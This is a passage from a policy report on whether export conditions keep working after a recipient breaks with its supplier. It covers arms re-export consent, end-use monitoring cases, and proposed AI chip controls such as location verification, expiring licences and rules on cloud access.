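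After a break, the remaining leverage is therefore mostly over the recipient's suppliers, shippers and foreign customers. That leverage can still be considerable. Huawei lost the chips TSMC made for it because TSMC needed American equipment, regardless of what Huawei itself needed. Some products also require something from the vendor after delivery. If a customer is added to the Entity List and a licence requirement follows, the vendor generally needs the same authorisation to renew a software key as to ship the product again. But goods that need no renewals keep working, and BIS has fewer companies it can put pressure on each time foreign firms learn to replace an American part.

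The United States has partly dealt with this by persuading other supplier countries to adopt their own controls. US regulations set no de minimis level for certain lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, if they are going to plants that make advanced chips. This rule exempts machines from a country that has put them on its own control list, as Japan did in 2023 and the Netherlands in 2024. A Dutch machine then needs permission from the Dutch government, which has courts and customs officers where the maker works. The Dutch controls apply whether or not the machine contains an American part. They still don't require China's consent, but the Dutch government can change them.

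## What do arms sales show about consent and inspection after delivery?

American re-export rules bind foreign holders whether or not their governments agree. For weapons, the United States also gets a promise from the buyer's government. Section 3 of the Arms Export Control Act, codified as *Eligibility for defense services or defense articles* (2010), allows the US government to sell weapons only to a country that has agreed to use them for the purposes for which it received them. The country must also protect them about as well as the United States would and get the president's consent before passing them to anyone outside its own government.

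The buyer makes these promises in the sales contract, called a letter of offer and acceptance. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), the Pentagon agency that manages these sales, publishes the *Letter of Offer and Acceptance (LOA) Standard Terms and Conditions*, which permit uses such as internal security, legitimate self-defence and United Nations operations. The buyer may not modify or copy an item without American consent, or pass on copies and derivatives, so the contract also covers some derived products. The buyer must also admit American inspectors on request. DSCU's *LOA Standard Terms and Conditions* (2024) explains that recipients of weapons paid for with American aid sign a separate agreement.

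None of these promises has an end date. Section 3 has no provision releasing the buyer when an alliance ends, but it also has no express survival clause like the one for nuclear safeguards. Either side can cancel the contract only before delivery, so a buyer that already has the aircraft has no contractual way to withdraw. DSCA's *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the agency's manual, describes monitoring as running "from title transfer until disposal". A government also needs the State Department's permission before it scraps an old jet or puts it in a museum.

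The president may consent to a transfer only if the United States would itself supply the weapon to the new recipient. For major weapons that remain usable, the new recipient must also promise to get the president's consent before passing them on again. Congress normally has thirty days to block an expensive transfer, or fifteen if the recipient is NATO, one of its members or one of five other close partners.

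The contract offers much less help if the buyer breaks its promises. The two governments must settle disputes by consultation and may not take them to an international tribunal or any other third party. The main sanction is to stop selling. Under Section 3, a country that substantially violates any of the promises becomes ineligible for American credit to buy arms, but cash sales stop only if the violation is use for an unauthorised purpose. Even then, the president can let cash sales continue on security grounds unless Congress objects by joint resolution. A buyer that gives weapons away without permission therefore risks less under this section if it can pay cash than if it needs credit.

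### End-use certificates

An *end-use certificate* is a recipient's signed statement of who will use an item, for what purpose, and whether it may be passed on. The State Department's form, the DSP-83, covers classified items and the more significant weapons that companies export under licence. It lists the goods, the end user and the country of destination. The American exporter, the foreign company that takes delivery and the end user all sign it, and the department can also require a signature from the end user's government.

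The foreign company and the end user promise on the form that, without the department's written approval, they will not re-export, resell or otherwise dispose of the goods outside the named country or to anyone else. The foreign government promises not to authorise re-export or resale without that approval.

A company's signature binds only the company, but an authorised official can bind the state. Under international law, a state keeps its obligations when its government changes, even after a revolution, so suppliers care who signs. When one country wants to give American weapons to another, DSCA requires assurances signed by someone who can bind the new recipient's entire government, usually a foreign ministry official. If a defence ministry official signs instead, the American embassy must confirm in writing that the signature is binding.

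Certificates are also easy to forge. In 2002 United Nations investigators found that about 200 tonnes of Serbian weapons had reached Liberia, which was under an arms embargo, with the help of a false Nigerian certificate. The exporting government could have asked Nigeria whether it had ordered the weapons.

Vague wording is a problem in sales contracts as well as certificates, even when the signature is genuine. *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes an aircraft that its foreign owner may have been using for unauthorised purposes. The State Department decided there was no violation because the contract had not clearly limited how the owner could use the aircraft.

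### Golden Sentry and Blue Lantern

In *end-use monitoring*, the supplier checks after delivery that an item is where it should be and is being used as promised. The United States has two such programmes for arms. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*, the Pentagon's Golden Sentry covers sales by the US government, and the State Department's Blue Lantern covers sales by companies.

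Most Golden Sentry checks are *routine*. Military staff at the embassy look at American equipment while on other business, such as a visit to an air base. They must record at least one observation every quarter, which is not very demanding in a country with hundreds of American vehicles.

Enhanced monitoring is much stricter. American specialists usually have to certify the storage site before delivery. Officials then inspect the site's security every year and check the items against a list of serial numbers. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if one was broken, examined the missile for tampering.

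DSCA's *Enhanced End Use Monitoring Criteria SAMM Chapter 8 Update* (May 2026) set out clearer grounds for putting an item under enhanced monitoring: the loss of critical military technology, the exposure of encryption, and the danger that terrorists could get a weapon that is easy to carry and hide. The current list is not public. In 2020, according to the National Law Review, the programme covered night-vision devices, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, drones and several other types of missile.

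Since 2022, a buyer in a war zone has been able to count the items itself if inspection visits are too dangerous. It sends barcode scans or inventory reports with the serial number, date and condition of each item. American staff enter these in the database as "Observed by Partner Nation", so that anyone using the figures knows they rely on the buyer's own reports.

Blue Lantern checks can take place before the department grants a licence, before shipment or after delivery. In the 2025 fiscal year, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the department began checks on more than 390 licences or applications in 82 countries. It closed more than 350 cases, of which 27 per cent were unfavourable, down from more than a third the year before. The most common reason was a refusal to cooperate, which rose from 32 cases to 55, more than half of the roughly 95 unfavourable cases.

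The department looks for risky deals to check, partly by comparing applications with a watch list of about 295,000 names, so the 27 per cent doesn't estimate how often buyers break their promises. An unfavourable result may also mean only that a warehouse was insecure or that nobody could confirm a delivery. The refusals are more worrying because the department could not find out whether anything was wrong.

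### Counting weapons and investigating misuse

Inspectors can use serial numbers to confirm that a missile is still in its container, but not to determine whether an air force used a bomb for self-defence. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's monitoring was not designed to detect use for an unauthorised purpose, although Section 3 penalises this violation most heavily.

Even when the Pentagon learns of a possible violation, the State Department may do little about it. By February 2025 the Pentagon's database contained 158 incidents, of which 53 were still open. The State Department had known about 23 of those for more than three years. The database had no information about the status or findings of an investigation for 76 of the 158 incidents.

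In one incident, an adversary obtained an American anti-tank missile. The Pentagon recorded its serial number, but the responsible State Department official told GAO that he had never investigated the case, even though the database listed it as closed in 2024.

The law requires the State Department to tell Congress promptly about substantial violations that "may have occurred", but officials said they usually waited until they had confirmed a violation. From January 2019 to February 2025 they reported three. Two involved American vehicles operated by a hostile armed group in a country that GAO does not name. GAO also examined incidents in twelve countries and found that US officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to those countries while the incidents were under investigation. The department accepted GAO's six recommendations, but GAO still listed all six as open in June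 2026.

Some problems don't need a formal investigation. An embassy officer who sees the wrong lock on a door can ask the host to change it. But a Pentagon official told GAO that staff might not report badly secured night-vision devices because they feared damaging relations with the host. Norway had less at stake with Israel, and it still left the heavy water it had supplied uninspected for decades. The Commerce Department OIG (2026), the department's internal auditor, found a similar problem with civilian goods. The department's specialists did not always open an investigative lead after an unfavourable check.

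### German howitzers and Swiss ammunition

In January 2022, as Russian troops gathered near Ukraine, Estonia wanted to give Ukraine some howitzers that had once belonged to East Germany. Germany had sold them to Finland after reunification, and Finland later passed them to Estonia. Thirty-one years after East Germany ceased to exist, Estonia still had to ask Germany for approval to pass them on. Germany did not agree until 26 February, two days after the full-scale invasion began.

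In January 2023 the Polish prime minister said that Poland might send its German-made Leopard 2 tanks to Ukraine without Germany's permission. Poland then applied for permission, and Germany announced its approval the next day.

Germany was supplying Ukraine with Gepard anti-aircraft vehicles and asked Switzerland for permission to send about 12,400 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for them. Switzerland refused more than once, citing its neutrality and a law against supplying countries at war. It also turned down a Danish request to send armoured vehicles and a Spanish request to send anti-aircraft guns. Switzerland could not have physically stopped Germany from sending the rounds, but Germany kept its promise not to re-export them without Swiss consent. It instead ordered 300,000 new rounds from Rheinmetall, a German company that set up its own production line for them.

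The German government could change its mind over a weekend because it was free to decide, whereas the Swiss government said that the law left it no choice. In December 2025 the Swiss parliament voted to let about 25 countries, most of them Western, pass on Swiss arms in most cases without asking for permission, and opponents set out to force a referendum.

The old Swiss rule had a reasonable purpose. In 2012, hand grenades that Switzerland had sold to the United Arab Emirates turned up in the Syrian civil war. The Emirates had given some of them to Jordan.

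### American vehicles in Yemen

The Emirates and Saudi Arabia intervened in Yemen's civil war in 2015 and armed local militias there. In February 2019 CNN reported that American-made weapons, including mine-resistant armoured vehicles, had gone to several of these militias, and that some of the vehicles had ended up with the Houthis, the movement the two countries were fighting.

The Emirates denied any violation, and an Emirati official argued that one militia's equipment was still in the coalition's possession because the militia was under Emirati supervision. The Arms Export Control Act allows possession by an "officer, employee, or agent" of the buyer, and a militia under Emirati command might loosely be called an agent. But under DSCA's current manual, only a freight forwarder counts as an agent for this purpose, which excludes the militia.

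American officials could hardly have checked serial numbers on a Yemeni front line, and it was reporters who found the vehicles. This is not unusual. GAO counted twelve incidents in the Pentagon's database that officials had learned about from the news or social media. In May 2020 the State Department still approved the sale to the Emirates of up to 4,569 more used American vehicles of the same general type.

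### Venezuela's F-16s and Iran's F-14s

Venezuela bought 24 American F-16 fighters in the early 1980s. Relations worsened after Hugo Chávez became president, and he accused the United States of breaking the contract by withholding spare parts. In May 2006 the United States banned arms sales to Venezuela. An adviser to Chávez then said he had recommended selling the aircraft to another country, perhaps Iran. The State Department replied that Venezuela could not resell them without written American consent.

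Chávez's complaint resembled India's over Tarapur, that a supplier which stops supplying can no longer insist on its conditions. But if Venezuela's contract resembled today's standard terms, his complaint was weaker in one respect, because Venezuela's promise not to transfer the aircraft did not depend on the supplier promising parts for as long as the aircraft lasted.

Venezuela never sold the F-16s, but the promise may have had little to do with that. A buyer would have faced the same shortage of parts for twenty-year-old fighters, and a dispute with the United States. Venezuela bought Russian fighters but kept the F-16s, and in September 2025, according to press reports, two of them flew close to an American destroyer in the Caribbean.

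Iran's F-14s are the harder case because Iran became an enemy of the United States. Before the 1979 revolution, the Shah's government had received 79 of the fighters and long-range missiles for them. The new government inherited the Shah's promises along with the aircraft. The United States stopped supplying parts and maintenance, and American inspectors could not visit the bases.

Iran flew the F-14s throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. It took parts from some aircraft to repair others, learned to make parts itself and bought more through smugglers. Some of the smuggled parts came from the Pentagon's sales of surplus equipment. Congress banned the sale of F-14 parts in 2008, after the US Navy had retired the aircraft and the Pentagon had begun shredding its old ones. Iran still had some F-14s in June 2025, when Israel released footage of strikes on two of them at an airport in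 Tehran.

The parts embargo did limit Iran, which could fly far fewer than 79 aircraft at any one time and whose fleet shrank over the years. But an embargo works slowly, and it hinders permitted missions as well as forbidden ones. It also doesn't prevent a transfer, since foreign engineers can learn a great deal from a fighter that no longer flies. Stories that Iran let Soviet experts examine an F-14 have circulated for decades, and the United States had no inspectors in Iran to check them.

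Estonia and Germany respected consent rights because they wanted to stay on good terms with the supplier. Inspections also require access, which even a willing host may be unable to provide in the middle of a war. A shortage of parts can constrain a recipient without goodwill or access. It is the only one of these controls that had much effect on Iran after 1979, and it would probably have had less if the F-14 had been simpler to maintain.

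Newer weapons increase this dependence. The F-35 fighter needs regular software updates and fresh data about enemy radars as well as parts. In March 2025 the American office that runs the programme denied rumours that it could switch the aircraft off remotely. Even without such a switch, the United States could make an F-35 steadily less useful against modern air defences by withholding updates, though the aircraft would still fly for a while.

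### The buyers' complaint

Many buyers regard these conditions as an intrusion on their sovereignty. In 2008 India's national auditor criticised the purchase of a second-hand American warship because the terms restricted the ship's use in offensive operations and let American officials inspect it. The next year India and the United States agreed on standard monitoring terms, which reportedly let India choose the time and place of inspections. The standard American contract allows for this by accepting "other means" of verification if both governments agree.

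The usual reply that nobody has to buy is fair for a first purchase, but less convincing for a country whose air force already relies on American aircraft, missiles and pilot training and would need many years to replace them.

Some buyers turn to other suppliers. The Emirates suspended talks on buying the F-35 in December 2021, citing "sovereign operational restrictions" along with cost and technical requirements. In the same month they ordered 80 French Rafale fighters, although Emirati officials said the Rafales were not a replacement. American restrictions can also affect French sales. In 2018 the United States held up a French sale of cruise missiles to Egypt because the missiles contained an American component, and France began work on replacing it.

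The effect of re-export rules on overall arms sales is hard to measure. Swiss arms exports fell from 955 million francs in 2022 to 697 million in 2023, after Switzerland refused to let other countries re-export Swiss-made arms to Ukraine, and the Swiss arms industry blamed the rules for lost orders. But Qatar had bought more than 200 million francs' worth in 2022, largely air defences, and a one-off order of that size could explain most of the drop.

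The conditions can also survive a change of supplier. In January 2024 Ecuador announced that it would give the United States old Russian-made weapons, which Washington wanted for Ukraine, in return for new American equipment worth $200 million. Russia objected that Ecuador had promised not to transfer the weapons without Russian consent. Russia, which bought about a fifth of Ecuador's bananas, then stopped buying them from five Ecuadorian exporters, officially because of an insect pest. Within weeks Ecuador had dropped the plan, and Russia lifted the ban.

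## Could conditions on AI chips keep working after the recipient leaves?

A shortage of spare parts gradually wore down Iran's F-14 fleet. AI chips need much less upkeep than fighters, so after falling out with a customer, a supplier would have to rely more on legal duties, inspections and controls built into the chips. The United States already attaches conditions to many chip exports, but most of them depend on the customer's continued cooperation.

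### Who has promised what so far

Since 15 January 2026, BIS has decided case by case whether to license sales to China of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200, which is one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips. Before that, its default was to refuse. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that most of the promises are made by the exporter to BIS. The exporter certifies that military and other barred users will not receive the chips or get remote access to them, and that an independent American laboratory will test every shipment.

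The Chinese customer has to vet its own users and protect the site. If the customer sells AI services, the exporter must also verify that the customer will not transfer model weights without disclosing the transfer, and that barred parties will have no remote access to algorithms trained on the chips, according to Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026). These conditions therefore cover some products derived from the chips, but they include no commitment from the Chinese government.

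The rule sets no period for the customer's duties. An American export licence normally lasts four years, but that term only limits when the exporter may ship. American re-export rules still apply to the chips, so a resale in 2035 could need permission. The customer's duty to screen users also continues, but BIS would struggle to enforce it against a Chinese company that no longer wanted American chips. Morgan Lewis suggests that exporters collect periodic certificates from their customers, but a customer that has broken with its supplier can stop sending them.

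The January rule has had little practical use. Chinese customs halted H200 imports at first, and officials reportedly told companies to buy the chips only if necessary. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

The large Gulf deals involve governments as well as companies. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised the United States that it would align its security rules more closely with American ones and protect American technology from diversion. That November the Commerce Department authorised exports to G42, an Emirati company, and Humain, a Saudi one, of up to the equivalent of 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Both companies had to meet strict security and reporting requirements, but the department's announcement did not include their text or an end date. A reporting duty that is only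 a condition of further supply would lose its force once the company stopped buying. A promise between governments could last as long as the chips stayed in the country, but only if the negotiators had written it to.

Nvidia also imposes its own terms. On 30 November 2026 it announced that *neoclouds* outside the United States, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, must use its Fleet Intelligence software to help prevent smuggling (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The neocloud owes this duty to Nvidia. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Nvidia can also take chips back from a customer whose data centre is running late, according to Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026). This is a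 private right of return, though its purpose is to keep scarce chips in use.

BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access requires data centres abroad to get a licence to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, about 760 H200s. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to comply. Like the January rule, the November rule requires no promise from the host government.

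### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require chip monitoring. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026 (Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*). On 3 December Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but it had not by 4 December.

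The supporters' main concern is smuggling. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, cites a Reuters report that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China. The version that Huizenga offered for the House defence bill in June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism must help to verify whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern. The department could choose among:

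- periodic audits or stocktakes at the customer's site;
- statements by an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls all the chips;
- electronic location checks through software or firmware (the basic software built into a device);
- any other method that gives enough confidence.

An August 2025 version of the Chip Security Act, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), required location verification before export. The March text is easier for industry to accept, but a customer might now face only an audit. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the March text calls for "periodic" audits, not surprise ones, so a smuggler could prepare. Rehman also calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after the Act passes.

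The Act would do less about an exit than about smuggling. It applies when someone exports a chip or moves it to a new holder, so chips already in a foreign data centre fall outside it until they change hands. It is also designed to detect diversion, and a government that expels the inspectors but leaves every chip in place has broken its promises without diverting anything. The Commerce Department could respond by declaring the country a destination of concern, but that wouldn't give it any new way to monitor the data centre.

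### How a supplier could check

The simplest tool is a registry of serial numbers. Chipmakers and sellers already keep their own sales records. The June text would allow but not require the Commerce Department to record each exported chip's location and current user. A government registry on that scale is still a proposal.

BIS officials already inspect some exports on site after delivery, and Nvidia plans to send its own inspectors (Udinmwen, 2026, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). An inspector can compare serial numbers with the registry and see whether the machines are running. But inspectors can be fooled, and the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* discusses a 2026 smuggling case in which the suspects allegedly did this.

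Location verification is in early use. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips and uses data from the servers together with the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). A strict version of the delay check works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
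2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.
4. The signal had to travel both ways, so the chip can be no further away than the delay multiplied by the signal's speed, divided by two.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip delay allows for at most 100 kilometres of distance. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Malaysia after 1.5 milliseconds, the chip is within 150 kilometres. Some links are faster than fibre, so a cautious inspector would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 225 kilometres. Even at that speed, a reply from a chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 30 milliseconds.

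A fast reply is good evidence that the chip is nearby, because no signal can travel faster than light, but a slow reply proves very little, since a busy network or an indirect cable route also causes delay. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the best accuracy is about 20 miles. That distance corresponds to only a third of a millisecond in fibre. This accuracy is enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not a commercial data centre from an army base across town.

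Nvidia's industry association has called the Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He has nothing in writing, but his account is more believable because Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence a few weeks later. It is harder to tell whether the method works against a holder who wants to defeat it.

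Part of the technology for signed workload reports already exists. Recent Nvidia chips can sign a statement about their own firmware and security settings, which helps show that a chip is genuine and runs approved software, but not what model it is training. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly save a signed fingerprint of the weights they are working on. An inspector could later repeat parts of the declared training run and check whether the fingerprints match. Researchers have tried related checks on small models, so this method is best described as a prototype.

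An expiring licence is the only one of these methods that could stop a chip from working. The chip would work for a set period, such as ninety days, and then shut down or slow down unless it received a new signed authorisation. For AI chips this remains a proposal. In 2024 James Petrie published a design that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update, and he thought existing chips with common security features could support it within a year. Foster intends to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips.

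### A state with 100,000 chips walks out

In this hypothetical case, a state holds 100,000 H200-class chips under an agreement that uses all of these methods. The operating licences last ninety days, with renewals spread evenly over that period. The government then expels the inspectors and disconnects the data centres from foreign networks on the same day. The table shows what control the supplier still has.

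| Method | After a day | After a year | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | A full list of the chips | Can identify any chip that turns up elsewhere | The same, but with no record of which chips have failed |
| Site inspection | A recent count | A count that is a year old | A baseline, if inspectors return |
| Location checks | An alarm, as 100,000 chips fall silent | Nothing, unless someone reconnects a chip | Nothing, unless someone reconnects a chip |
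| Workload reports | A record up to the exit | Nothing new, though offline chips may still be saving logs | Possible evidence of past use, if the state has kept the logs |
| Ninety-day licences | About 99 per cent of the chips still run | No chips run, unless the state has defeated the control | Depends on whether the state has defeated the control |
| Parts and software | Almost no effect | Perhaps 3,000 to 9,000 chips lost | Perhaps 14,000 to 38,000 chips lost, and the rest are outdated |

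The location checks are most useful in the first hour after the recipient leaves. A single chip may stop responding because of a broken cable, but if 100,000 stop, the supplier knows something has happened and can halt further shipments the same day. After that, the checks provide no new information. The supplier could still monitor the site by satellite. A fleet of this size, with its servers and cooling, would use roughly 150 megawatts, and satellites can often detect whether a large site is giving off heat, though not whether the chips are being used to design medicines or weapons.

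The first few weeks matter a great deal. An H200 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the kind of arithmetic used in training. If the whole fleet of about 100,000 chips runs at 40 per cent of that speed, it does 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and reaches a total of 10²⁶ in about 29 days. The United States used that total as the threshold for its control on model weights, which it has since dropped.

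A ninety-day licence therefore expires too late to prevent such a run. If renewals are evenly spread, the chips have an average of 45 days left when the state leaves, enough for about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations. A state that planned ahead would renew every licence the day before leaving and have the full ninety days. Thirty-day licences would cut the average to 15 days, about half of what the run needs, though a state that renewed everything first could still just about finish. Licensing a fixed amount of computing instead would limit the total whenever the state left.

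### Breakdowns and old age

Chips wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips in 2024, it recorded 220 interruptions over 54 days from faults in the chips or their memory, equivalent to about 9 per cent of the chips a year. Many of those faults could probably be fixed by a restart or repair, so the share of chips that fail permanently should be lower. The table assumes annual losses of between 3 and 9 per cent, which would leave 62,000 to 86,000 chips running after five years. Losses could increase towards the end of that period, as power supplies and cooling pumps also age.

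The state could take parts from dead machines to repair others, as Iran did with its fighter jets, and buy more from smugglers. It would also keep the software it already had. Drivers, the programs that let a computer use its chips, keep working after their maker stops sending updates. The state would no longer get security fixes and might have trouble running newer models, some of which use compact number formats that the H200 has no special circuits for. Its own programmers could work around much of this.

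Obsolescence probably hurts the state more than breakdowns do. If the best new chips double in speed every two years, a chip made in the fifth year will be nearly six times as fast as an H200. The surviving fleet would then match only 11,000 to 15,000 new chips. A state trying to compete with the leading AI companies would be far behind.

But a state that falls behind can still do harm. Even with 62,000 chips, it could repeat its 10²⁶-operation run in about seven weeks, and by then better training methods would probably produce a more capable model from the same amount of computation. Obsolescence offers some reassurance to a supplier worried about economic or military rivalry, but little to one worried about a particular dangerous ability, such as help with biological weapons.

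### The dispute over remote disabling

An expiring licence shuts a chip down if no signal arrives to renew it. If a state disconnected its data centre, the obvious first move in an exit, the chips would work only until their licences expired. People often call any control of this kind a *kill switch*, but a kill switch needs a signal to reach the chip, so a state can defeat it by unplugging the network cable.

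The supporters' best argument is that every method except a control built into the chip either needs the holder's cooperation or only produces information, and the cases of North Korea and Israel suggest that information alone may change very little. Petrie also argues that chips with such a control might be safe enough to sell to customers that export rules would otherwise exclude. The buyer would be able to use the chips without fully controlling them, rather like the host of a black-box enrichment plant.

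Nvidia opposes building a permanent way to disable a chip into its hardware. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* that such a mechanism is a flaw hackers could exploit and that it would damage trust in American technology. He compared it with the Clipper chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access, which failed after experts found weaknesses. Reber accepted software features that the customer chooses and controls.

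On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator pointed to calls in Congress for tracking and to claims by American experts that Nvidia already had the technology for tracking and remote shutdown. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor. The regulator had an interest in steering Chinese companies towards Chinese chips, so its questions are weak evidence that a backdoor existed. But they strongly suggest that a government will treat even a proposal for remote control as a reason to distrust the product.

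Reber's argument is strongest against a secret control, or one that can disable a chip at any moment. A licensing system that both sides know about is easier to justify, but a thief who stole the signing key could issue licences to everyone. If attackers took the licensing service offline for long enough, honest customers' chips would stop working too. Longer licences reduce that danger, because a customer that renews a 90-day licence halfway through can survive a 45-day outage. But they also give a departing state more computing, so no licence period works well for both protecting customers and limiting that state.

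The supplier's government could also abuse its power to refuse renewals by using it in a tariff dispute, much as the United States and China have used export rules against each other. A country whose hospitals and banks ran on the chips would have to give in or lose the use of them. India resented the Tarapur fuel cutoff for decades, even though it had time to find another supplier. An agreement could limit refusals to listed events and let an outside body decide whether one had occurred. Many buyers would still prefer Chinese chips without such a control, especially if those chips were nearly as good.

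Congress has so far avoided endorsing the idea. Huizenga's text does not direct the Commerce Department to require physical changes to chips or anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a set area). But it doesn't forbid these measures, and it asks the department to study ways to prevent unauthorised use, so a later administration might decide it could require them.

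### How long would the controls hold?

All the electronic methods depend on the chip keeping its key secret and running only approved firmware. A state that has expelled the inspectors can work undisturbed on extracting the key and getting unapproved firmware to run, with thousands of chips to practise on.

Published estimates of how well these controls resist tampering are mostly cautious and imprecise. Petrie concedes that physical attacks could defeat his firmware design, but thinks they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. In October 2025 academic researchers reported that they had extracted signing keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. They could then fake some of the security reports that Nvidia's chips rely on. Their result is a reason not to take a maker's assurances on trust, though it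 doesn't show that every control on an AI chip is that cheap to break. Huizenga's text would rightly require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of tampering on a large scale.

The number of chips matters because some attacks have to be repeated on each one. If a physical attack took ten hours of skilled work per chip, 100,000 chips would take a million hours, or about 500 people working for a year. A state could afford that, though it would lose a year of computing and probably ruin some of the chips. A firmware flaw would be far worse for the supplier, because the state could use it on every chip at once. The supplier also couldn't repair the flaw, because the state would refuse the update. An expiring licence on today's chips would probably delay a determined state for months or a few years, and a less capable one for longer.

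The legal duty is the most durable part of the arrangement, provided that its terms last as long as the chips, but it does the least by itself. The supplier learns of a breach almost at once, because the chips stop reporting, but it then knows less and less about what the state is doing with them. No condition now known to be in force preserves the supplier's ability to stop the breach. Expiring licences could preserve it for a time, if a chipmaker built them in before delivery and the buyer accepted them. They would stop only the chips, so the state could still move a model it had already trained to other hardware it owned.

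## What can a supplier still control after it has provided cloud access?

A supplier that rents out its chips can cut off access by closing the customer's account, so it doesn't need a licence that expires. But the customer can keep what it produced during the rental, including trained weights, processed data and answers from the supplier's models. Its staff will also have learned how to run a large training job. How much the customer can keep depends mostly on the kind of service it used.

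### Three kinds of access

With *raw computing*, the customer rents chips by the hour, runs its own programs on them and can usually download any model it trains. The provider knows who the customer is, how many chips it used and how much data it moved, but not necessarily what the programs did.

With a *hosted model*, the customer sends questions over the internet and receives only the answers, while the weights stay on the supplier's machines. Some developers also fine-tune a hosted model on a customer's data and let the customer use the result without handing over the new weights.

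The third kind is a data centre that the supplier runs on the recipient's territory. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a large project in Abu Dhabi, and the American companies OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it.

| Service | What the supplier has after a break | What the recipient has after a break |
|---|---|---|
| Raw computing | The chips and the usage records | Its data, its code and any weights it downloaded |
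| Hosted model | The chips, the model and any fine-tuned versions | The answers it saved |
| Data centre on the recipient's soil | Legal ownership of its equipment, and any keys it keeps abroad | Whatever it downloaded, and the site itself if the state seizes it |

When a supplier rents out raw computing power, the effect of cutting off access depends on when the supplier does it. Suppose a customer rents enough chips to complete a 29-day training run, and the supplier closes the account on day 20. The run stops at once. But developers save copies of a model as they train it, and if the customer has downloaded the latest copy, it has a model with about 70 per cent of the planned training. The customer can use that model as it is or finish training it elsewhere.

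A cloud supplier can cut off its services, but it loses control of any data the customer has already moved elsewhere. In August 2025, *The Guardian* and two partner publications reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers in Europe. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, reviewed its own business records rather than the customer's files. In September it disabled some storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. According to *The Guardian*, Unit 8200 had already moved the recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first report.

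### Keys, staff and the building

A host government that falls out with a supplier can take over a data centre on its territory within hours, but what it gains beyond the hardware depends on who holds the encryption keys.

Operators normally encrypt the models and data on their disks. If the supplier keeps the keys abroad and withdraws them in time, the host government can't read the disks. A running model is more exposed because its weights must be in the chips' memory. Cutting the power clears that memory, so the supplier wants to shut the machines down before soldiers reach the server room, while the host government wants to keep them running. Some newer chips also encrypt their memory, though a government that holds the machines could try to break that protection.

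A shutdown command needs a working connection, so a safer design would have the machines erase their keys after, say, an hour without contact. But an ordinary cable fault lasting more than an hour would then also shut down every customer's service.

The staff are another weak point. Foreign engineers may leave, or the host may detain them. Local engineers will probably stay, and they know how the site works. The supplier should therefore ensure that the staff on site cannot unlock the model, alone or together. This also protects them, since there is less reason to threaten people who cannot unlock it.

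Recipients may reasonably want their own encryption keys. A health ministry that stores patient records on an American company's machines doesn't want the company or a US court to be able to read them. The ministry can hold the keys to its records while the supplier holds the keys to its model.

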